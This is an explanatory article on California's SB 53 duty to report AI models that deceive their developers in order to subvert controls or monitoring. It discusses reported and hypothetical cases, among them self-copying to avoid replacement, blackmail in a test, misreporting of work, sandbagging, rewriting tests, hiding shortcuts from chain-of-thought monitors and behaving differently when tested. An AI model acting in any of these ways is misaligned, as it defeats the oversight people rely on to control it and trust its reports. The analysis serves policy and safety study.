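# Reporting AI deception found during testing: the legal duty and the meaning of "materially increased catastrophic risk"

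## The law and the behaviour it covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the companies that build the most advanced AI models to report certain safety incidents to the state. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this even if nobody is harmed.

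State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, gave an example in September 2025, while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Developers put controls on their models to stop them from helping users build biological weapons. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, explains that if, during routine testing, a developer catches a model lying about how well those controls work, and the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophic harm, the developer must disclose the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The example involves no weapon or victim, and the model may not even be on sale yet, but the model has given the developer a false result on a safety test.

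### How developers test a frontier model

The models at issue are foundation models, which learn from a broad body of data and can do a wide range of tasks. They underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. SB 53 classes a foundation model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes the original training run and any later rounds that adjust the model's behaviour. Computing power is a rough indicator of a model's ability, since most of the progress in AI has come from using more of it.

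Developers test such models before release and often afterwards. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model could talk a novice through making a pathogen. Others measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do with its abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the two as separate questions, because a model that can complete a task may seldom attempt it. Developers also test the safeguards meant to stop a capable model from giving dangerous help. Testers act as attackers and look for "jailbreaks", which are ways of asking that get past the safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute described finding jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. It also found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months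 earlier. Developers may rely heavily on such measurements when deciding whether to release a model.

A model can spoil these measurements in several ways. It can do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging and which the AI Security Institute tests for. A developer who takes the low score as accurate may then fit weaker safeguards than the model needs. The model can also make its safeguards look better than they are by refusing dangerous requests whenever the situation looks like a test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed to evidence that models can often detect an evaluation, so test results could understate the harm a model would do in ordinary use. The report described the effects at that time as benign. In the case closest to Wiener's, a developer asks a model to check its own safeguards or summarise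 the results, and the model reports a pass where there was a failure.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which it defines in four parts. One part covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them in effect has the model.) Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A third covers loss of control of a frontier model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury.

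The remaining part, the deception provision, applies to a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" and does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The phrase "to subvert" can be read as referring to either the aim of the deception or its effect. Behaviour that a developer's test was designed to provoke does not count. The deception must also happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

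Two of the four parts require a death or an injury, one requires catastrophic harm, and the deception provision requires no harm at all. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model and did nothing with them, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report. The same is true if a model escaped its developer's control for a week and hurt nobody, unless it also deceived the developer in the process. Earlier drafts of the bill covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that late amendments had narrowed certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The deception provision was also amended, but its final version requires increased risk rather than injury.

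The fourth part of the definition, which covers deception, is easy to miss. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) describes the reporting duty as covering only deaths, injuries and the materialization of a catastrophic risk, which is accurate for the other three parts but omits deception. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists all four. It also refers to "a high bar", and adds that less information sharing may make it harder for governments to deal with future harms.

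Lawmakers trimmed the list to incidents that cause actual injuries, but kept one kind that can be reportable even if no one is hurt. The California Legislature's findings help explain why. They declare that prompt reports let the government respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge in frontier models. Most capabilities are discovered through the developer's own tests. If a model has corrupted those tests, the state may not learn of the danger until one of the other three kinds of incident has killed or injured someone.

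The provision is also narrower than the word "deception" suggests, as several examples described to lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show. During testing, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out, and told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight. In another experiment, a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the machine where the new version was to go. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 indicated that it would resort to blackmail after researchers let it learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Few of these would be reportable under SB 53. GPT-4 lied to a stranger rather than to OpenAI. The blackmail occurred in a scenario that researchers had built to see what the model would do, and the law excludes tests designed to provoke deception.

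### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The deception provision borrows its measure of seriousness from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which combines a size of harm with a way of causing it. On size, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident, so a thousand small frauds do not add up to a catastrophe. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

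- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The enacted text requires both the casualty or damage threshold and one of the three kinds of conduct. Summaries of the law sometimes treat these as separate. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the casualty and damage figures as one kind of catastrophic risk and the three kinds of conduct as others, so any escape from control would count, however trivial. Under the enacted text, a model that deceives its monitors creates a catastrophic risk only if there is some path from the deception to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That path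 is short in Wiener's example, where the developer wrongly believes the bioweapon controls are working and a user with bad intentions gets expert help.

The California Legislature also excluded some risks from the definition. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property. An incident that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not meet the $1 billion threshold because of that loss alone.

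The carve-out for public information is consistent with the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who urged policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. A search engine can lead someone to papers about deadly pathogens. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw the added danger of a frontier model in its ability to combine such material and guide a user through making something new.

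### Who has to report

The duty to report falls on every "frontier developer", meaning any person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Computing power the developer intends to use counts as well as power already used, so a developer can come under the law partway through a training run. The duty applies even if the model is never released. Cal OES's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, which would make little sense if the duty covered only released models.

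A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty to report incidents applies to frontier developers of any size, although Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that it applies only to large ones. They may have been thinking of the penalties, since only large developers face a civil fine for failing to report.

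In October 2025, when SB 53 was new, outside analysts estimated that only a handful of models had passed its threshold of 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected the other major laboratories to follow soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were below the threshold at the time, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers every year on whether to change these definitions. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

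### From SB 1047 to SB 53

This was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024 and would have governed how companies train and release large models as well as what they disclose. It would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, including a means of shutting the model down, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, and Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

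Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The governor agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading. The first objection seems somewhat inconsistent with the law Newsom signed a year later, which also selects models by computing power. The later law differed mainly in how much it required of the companies.

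After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers should draw on what the companies know about their own models and give outsiders the means to check it.

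One chapter made the case for adverse event reporting, which aviation and medicine have long used. American authorities collect reports of aircraft incidents and bad reactions to vaccines, and look for patterns that no single airline or doctor would see. Bommasani and colleagues argued that a similar system for AI would reveal harms that regulators had not thought to list in advance. It would also be fairly cheap, because a company pays for reporting only when something has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has since added another reason, which is that some faults in AI agents may show up only in real use, so tests before release cannot catch them.

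The working group acknowledged that somebody has to define a reportable event, that the agency needs staff to read the reports, and that companies and practitioners in other fields have often failed to report even when the law required it. It advised starting with a narrow set of harms, because overly broad criteria "risk drowning signal in noise", and revising the list as reports accumulate.

SB 53's short list of incidents follows that advice. The deception provision, though, is closer to another passage of the report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. According to that passage, sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviour, including ways around the mechanisms meant to oversee them, so oversight must also cover a company's internal testing. The provision does not come directly from the chapter on adverse events, which was about what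 happens after a model is in use.

Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025. By early September, amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed it. The Los Angeles Times quoted the association's objection that the bill made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The deception provision is the item on the incident list most open to that objection, because it is the only one that applies before any harm is done.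 Newsom signed the bill on September 29, a year to the day after the veto. The three leaders of the working group welcomed the law as a move towards "trust but verify", according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).

### The claim to a world first

Senator Scott Wiener's office called the duty to disclose dangerous deception by AI systems "a world-first requirement". The reporting systems that the working group had studied cover events such as crashes, illnesses and security breaches, whereas this duty begins when a product misleads the people inspecting it. Wiener's office argued that the duty would matter more as companies put AI to more consequential uses.

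The same press release contrasted California's law, which makes companies publish their safety plans, with the European Union's AI Act, under which they show them privately to a government agency. This contrast applies only to safety plans. Reports of deception go to Cal OES and are exempt from the state's public records law. The law's novelty is in what developers have to report. Illinois and New York now have similar laws, and in November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting in California, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

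## Deciding whether the model deceived its developer

A developer that catches a model misleading its staff can check the other elements of SB 53's deception provision before considering catastrophic risk. Those elements are the deceptive techniques, their target, their connection with controls or monitoring, and the setting in which they appear. A finding that lacks any one of them is outside the provision. New York's amended RAISE Act adopts the same definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), so the same questions will arise there from 2027.

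These conditions exclude many incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by AI agents, found that nearly every incident it covered appears to fall outside the provision, though it did not analyse the law case by case.

An invented case helps explain the elements. A company uses its own frontier model as a coding agent and forbids it to touch the program that logs the agent's actions. One night the agent switches the log off for eleven minutes, makes a change it had no permission to make, switches the log back on, and tells the engineer that the job went normally. Somebody notices the gap in the log the next morning.

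### Deceptive techniques

SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". The blog post *More on SB 53* lists the phrase among the bill's "vague performance standards". The post raises this as a problem for lawsuits by employees, but the vagueness also makes it hard for a company to decide whether to file a report.

The agent's claim that the job went normally is the easy case because it is a false statement. Suppose the agent had instead sent the engineer an accurate list of the files it had changed but left out the log. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard view in philosophy that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief. This can be done without saying anything false, by leaving something out or by a feint, as in sport. An accurate but selective report can therefore be deceptive.

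Switching off the log is a form of concealment. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition that separates deception from concealment, because someone who hides a thing has not necessarily planted a false belief about it. The law's distinctions are less fine. The statute refers to techniques rather than statements, which seems broad enough to cover conduct. A fair reading would include concealment that leaves the developer believing something false, as a log with an unmarked gap does. It would exclude an agent that merely worked somewhere the developer had never thought to look.

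Finally, the agent might have turned the log off by accident, with a badly written command, and reported a normal job because it never noticed. Nearly everyone would exclude this honest error, but the reason for excluding it depends on whether deception requires intent.

### Whether the law requires intent

The deception provision does not use the word "intent". The Future of Privacy Forum described it as covering a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards", a paraphrase that adds intent and omits deception.

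Researchers disagree about what counts as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information in order to create a belief that the model itself considers false. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) also requires an intent to mislead, but adds that misleading must serve an objective, which a prompt can supply.

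Other definitions look only at effects, not at what happens inside the system. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception as any signal from an AI system that leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) also includes output that fails to acknowledge uncertainty. That would be unworkable as a reporting rule, though it may be useful for research. Chatbots give overconfident answers all the time, and a developer could hardly examine each one as a possible critical safety incident.

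California already has a law of deceit, and it does not always require an intent to lie. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists four kinds of deceit. The first is stating as fact something the speaker does not believe. The second is stating as fact something untrue that the speaker has no reasonable ground for believing. The third is suppressing a fact when the speaker has a duty to disclose it or has given other facts that mislead without it. The fourth is making a promise with no intention of keeping it.

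The California Supreme Court applied the second of these in 1954 to a soil tester who had told the buyers of two lots that the loose fill on them was 12 to 16 inches deep. It was three to six feet deep in places, and the tester conceded that he had "evidently made a mistake". In *Gagne v. Bertran*, Justice Traynor held that the buyers had established deceit because the tester had no reasonable ground for the claim and knew they would rely on it. They lost the award for other reasons, related to how the trial court had measured their loss. By analogy, an agent that reports a successful safety check it never ran would be deceitful even if it "believed" the check would have passed. The analogy is limited because the Civil Code defines deceit for suits between people, and nothing in SB 53 refers to that definition.

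The European Union's AI Act also uses the phrase "deceptive techniques", in its ban on harmful manipulation. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret it as presenting false or misleading information "with the objective or the effect" of deceiving people. No human has to intend the deception, since a system may learn to deceive because this improves its performance. Hallucination, where a system makes things up incidentally, generally does not count. But California's provision lacks the European ban's words "the objective, or the effect" and instead has "to subvert", which sounds more like a purpose.

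*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2025) borrows a scale from the study of animals to clarify what it would mean for a model to have a purpose. A stick insect deceives passively, by the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead is giving a conditioned response to a threat. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving tactically, because the bluff depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. The paper focuses mainly on tactical deception, which it describes as hard to tell from the conditioned kind.

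In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which decided whether to grant the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or may just have acquired a habit.

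"To subvert" is probably best read as covering any false impression that helps the model past a control, provided that this help explains why the behaviour occurs, whether through planning or because training rewarded it. The monitor fails in both cases, so a law about catastrophic risk has little reason to distinguish them. On this reading, the loan summaries would qualify and the accidental log failure would not. A developer could still argue in good faith for a stricter reading that requires planning, which the text does not rule out.

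### Against the frontier developer

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but the deception provision mentions only the developer. A model that lies to a customer is therefore presumably outside the provision, even if the customer loses money.

Deception of employees is harder to classify, because they are often users too. A model can deceive a company only through the people and systems that act for it. If the model lies to a safety tester about its own safeguards, as in Wiener's example, it has plainly deceived the developer. If it invents a quotation in a press release for a marketing assistant, it has misled an employee, but hardly the developer in any legally relevant sense.

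The engineer in the invented case falls between these two. The engineer was using the agent for work and had no formal job of supervising it, but oversight inside a large AI company also relies on the employees who use its models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one laboratory where staff report worrying behaviour by a model over an internal chat platform, and others then decide how intensively to investigate. Under such a system, everyone who uses the model helps monitor it, and a lie that stops an engineer from raising the alarm deprives the company of information it relies on. It is therefore too narrow to say that the agent lied only to a user who was also an employee.

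The broader reading also fits the state's reporting form, which must record whether an incident involved internal use. In internal use, the person talking to the model is nearly always an employee.

Deceiving a developer's automated monitors should also count as deceiving the developer. If a model words its output so that a monitoring program passes it, the developer believes the output was safe, even though no human has read anything false. Deceiving an outside firm that runs tests on the developer's behalf should count too. But if a customer, such as a bank, installs its own checks on a model and the model deceives them, the model has deceived the bank rather than the developer, unless it also gets past the developer's monitoring of the same traffic.

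### Controls and monitoring

SB 53 does not define these words either. In practice they cover several layers of measures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, has classifiers that screen requests and answers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also uses monitors that read the model's written reasoning and others that watch its actions, and a dedicated team responds to alerts. It hardens its training environments so that models have fewer loopholes to exploit. A client alert published by the National Law Review shortened the phrase to "safety controls", but the word "safety" is not in the statute's phrase. Permissions and spending limits are controls too, though deception about a spending limit will rarely lead to a catastrophe.

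A model can get around a control without deceiving anyone, as when an agent finds an unsecured route out of its test environment and takes it, leaving a complete record. The deception provision does not cover this case because it requires deception. A separate part of the statute requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", whether or not the model deceives anyone.

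A model can also deceive its developer without subverting any control. Much of the dishonesty that developers see comes from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it. An agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes, and then reports success, has deceived the engineer in order to finish the job, and the deception may have nothing to do with oversight. If the agent also hides the rewritten test from a monitor that would have stopped it, it is subverting monitoring as a means to the same end. That ought to be enough to meet the provision, which would cover very little if escaping oversight had to be the model's ultimate aim.

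Definitions also differ on whether the deception has to succeed. The definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* requires the target to end up with the false belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* starts from a psychological definition that covers an attempt "whether successful or not". SB 53 applies to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which more naturally describes an attempt. This reading is also more practical, because developers mostly learn of deception when it fails, as when a monitor catches the lie or someone notices a gap in the log. If only successful deception counted, developers would have to report mainly the cases they were least likely to discover.

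### What the evidence can establish

In the hypothetical case, the developer has a log with a gap in it, a report that contradicts the facts, and perhaps some pages of the agent's written reasoning. It can also run the same job again, but any of this evidence can be misleading.

The action log is the best evidence of what the model did. It can prove that the model switched off the logging program at 2.14 a.m., but not why. The log is also only as complete as the monitoring that produced it, and in this case the model could interfere with that monitoring.

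A contradiction between what a model did and what it reported is weaker evidence of deception than it looks. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses two coins, one to determine whether it trades on inside information and the other to determine whether it admits having done so. A quarter of the time the machine will trade and then deny it, which looks like lying even though nothing in the machine favours misleading anybody. Language models have some of this randomness, because they give every possible next word a score and software then picks a word partly by chance. Even a model that gives true answers much higher scores will therefore occasionally produce a false one.

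Shkolnikov's remedy is to compare falsehoods that would benefit the model with falsehoods that wouldn't. For example, a model that has made an illicit trade protects its gains by denying it, but a model that made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If the model tends to make false statements only when they benefit it, the benefit is probably part of the explanation. The developer in the invented case could run the job under two sets of rules, one that permits the agent to pause the log and one that forbids it. If the agent leaves the pause out of its report in both versions, it may just write poor reports. If it leaves the pause out only when pausing was forbidden, the developer has reason to suspect deception.

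That comparison requires repeated runs, but counting how often the model lies is less useful than testing what affects its lying. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play outside may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it stopped when its owner was obviously sceptical, that would be stronger evidence of deception. When a developer tries to reproduce a model's deception, the results are excluded from the reporting duty because the test is designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion doesn't apply to the original event, which happened in ordinary work.

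If an agent is asked why it switched off the log, its answer may be an explanation it put together after the event, whether it confesses to deception or denies it. Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with a guessing game. A researcher tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10, asks some questions, and finally asks for the number. With the randomness turned off until the last answer, every run is identical up to that point, yet the final answers can differ, so the model can't have settled on those different numbers beforehand.

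### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning (their "chain of thought") before they answer, and this is the closest thing a developer has to a record of motive. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI found that a second model reading this reasoning could detect reward hacking far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs. If the agent had written "turn off the log so they don't see this", the developer would have little basis for denying that it meant to deceive.

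The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The hints pointed to wrong answers, which the training rewarded. After this training alone, 88% of the model's responses exploited a hint without mentioning it. The figure was 6% when the researchers had first taught the model to admit the influence of hints. The way a developer trains its model therefore has a large effect on what the developer can find in the model's reasoning.

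Google reported a similar effect in October 2026, in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the course of the run, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

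In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. But the silence does not settle whether the model was deceiving anyone, because the training had in effect discouraged it from talking about shortcuts.

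Google now avoids training models directly against its monitors so that the models' reasoning stays informative, but this may not be enough. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in toy environments that penalised only the final answer. When researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, the model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a common training penalty for departing from earlier behaviour led a model to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

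Complicated reasoning is hard to hide, which offers some reassurance. Mowshowitz's review says that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that it then does worse on difficult tasks. Reasoning that shows no sign of deception is therefore better evidence of honesty on a hard task than on an easy one, such as switching off a log.

### The exclusion for elicitation tests

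The deception provision excludes behaviour that appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". In these evaluations, developers build scenarios that give the model a reason and an opportunity to lie, then record what it does. Without the exclusion, developers would be penalised for testing, because their tests would generate possible incidents to report that developers who never tested for deception would avoid.

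*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* is a good example of what it protects. Researchers trained models including GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, then tested them on tasks where it did serious harm. The rate of successful cheating rose from 28% to 78%. In another version, the training tasks involved no oversight, and the rate on tasks where cheating required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Three models that had received none of this training, including Gemini 3 Pro, cheated successfully on more than half the tasks where cheating both did serious harm and required evading oversight.

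The tasks were synthetic, all followed a similar pattern, and were designed to elicit this conduct, so the exclusion would apply however high the rates were. The same rates would be alarming in a log of ordinary work.

Elicited deception is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a well-known experiment, researchers had GPT-4 play an investment manager and gave it an inside tip. It traded on the tip and then hid this from a fictional boss, though nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov objects that the experiment supplied the role and the pressure to perform, so it does not prove that the model formed a deceptive aim of its own. Smith and colleagues raise the related problem of role-play, in which a model may take a fictional scene as an instruction to act the part. They add that a prompt can sometimes change what a model treats as true, so an apparent lie may be a sincere answer within the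 scenario.

Elicited deception can still be harmful, because a model that lies when it has a motive in testing may have the same motive in real use. The TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Gray Swan says the target should be very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

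### Deception in a test of something else

The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. Developers also use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full ability at something, such as biology or hacking. Eliciting hacking skill does not by itself bring a test within the exclusion.

If a model deceives its developer during a test of something other than deception, the exclusion should not apply. The Gemini models that broke into three real companies in May 2026 were being tested on their hacking skill, and nobody had planned for them to leave the test environment. Whether such a model also deceived anybody is a separate question, but being in a test would not settle whether the exclusion applies. Wiener's own example, which takes place during "routine testing", would make no sense if the exclusion covered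 every test.

A benchmark for cheating is harder to classify. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating. Suppose that a developer ran them and an agent not only cheated but also disabled the monitor and falsified its record. It would be better to judge this behavior by the opportunities the designers built in than by whether the test was meant to elicit dishonesty in general. The test was designed to elicit the tampering if they put the monitor there as a temptation, but not if the monitor was part of the company's real safeguards.

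Deliberate underperformance is probably the most important hard case. Smith and colleagues class it as tactical deception when a model does badly on a test because it reasons that a low score will get it released. A test of whether the model can help make a pathogen is designed to measure knowledge of biology, so the exclusion does not apply. If a developer instead sets up a special test in which the model has a reason to fail, any failure there is excluded. The pathogen test also looks like monitoring, since the developer uses the score to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. It is hard to prove that a low score was deliberate, because the model may not have known the answers, may have refused to give them, or may have been asked in the wrong way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance within its assessment of biological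 and other weapons, which is the right place to look for it.

### A model that suspects a test

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that Argon notices much more often than earlier Gemini models, and quotes it reasoning that a certain hack would make it "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It decided against the hack. OpenAI has published a similar passage from a test of deliberate underperformance, in which a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. The model considered whether anyone would know if it did, concluded that they would see the code run, and decided to obey.

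The statute's exclusion depends on how the developer designed the evaluation, not on what the model thinks is happening. The provision therefore covers a model that deceives its developer during real work because it mistakes the work for a test, if the other elements are present. The developer may argue that the model was only playing along, which is relevant to how dangerous the model is but does not bring the deception within the exclusion.

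A model may behave well because it picks up signs that it is being tested, in which case nobody can see anything wrong. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise evaluations, stops its bad behaviour during them, and resumes it afterwards. Under SB 53 this would be a way of subverting monitoring, but the typical safety test is not designed to reveal it. To establish it, the developer would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use and show that the difference came from recognising the test.

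A test can also exaggerate the danger a model poses in ordinary use. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Anthropic could get it to do both when a prompt told it that it would be graded and it could see the grader. This is a reason to exclude elicited behaviour, although plenty of ordinary work is also scored.

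### Whether a broad label defeats the duty

A developer might try to exploit the exclusion by declaring in its manual that every test it runs is designed partly to elicit deception. The statute contains little to stop this in advance. As Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out, SB 53 does not mandate any testing protocol or evaluation method, so developers can design and describe their tests as they like.

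Labeling a test as designed to elicit deception should not be enough to make it one. Whether it was designed for that purpose is a question of fact, which can be answered from its prompts, scenario and scoring. A biology exam that awards marks for correct answers, for example, contains nothing that could provoke or measure deception. A developer that relied on the label might also violate another section of SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. That section makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

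The objection is stronger against tests that really have two purposes. A company could add a few temptations to every capability test, or plant them throughout its agents' internal work, and truthfully say that it was checking for deception everywhere. This would be good safety practice, but it would make it hard to say where the evaluation ends, and only the company would have the records. The sensible rule is to exclude deception that the planted temptation provoked and count any other deception. To be believed later, a developer could record before each test which behaviour it is trying to provoke.

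### Where excluded findings may still appear

An excluded finding can still become public. When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If those assessments included tests for deception, the summary should reflect them. Some developers publish much more than a summary. Google's safety report on Argon, for example, is 217 pages long. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has sections on whether deception by the model could have significantly distorted the evidence for its safety.

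Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state's reporting portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts both these summaries and incident reports. An elicitation study of the company's own coding agents could well belong in a summary. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders who cannot see the internal models have little means of checking such a summary, and that a developer could understate the risks.

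The ban on misleading statements also means that a developer that has watched its model deceive testers cannot safely announce that the model is honest with them, though it can decline to comment. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The author replied that the required summaries prevent companies from staying completely silent.

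That reply holds for large developers that release their models. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, but it does not have to publish risk assessments or send the state summaries of internal use. If the developer provokes its model into deceiving it and writes up the result, SB 53 does not require the developer to show the result to anyone.

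## What counts as materially increased catastrophic risk

Even if a developer is satisfied that its model deceived it to get past the developer's controls, and that no test provoked the behaviour, California does not require a report unless the deception happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not define this phrase, and two careful companies with the same facts could disagree about whether it applies.

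California's statute defines "catastrophic risk" but not "materially increased". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. Under that definition, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased, foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the disaster, so the test uses "material" or "materially" three times.

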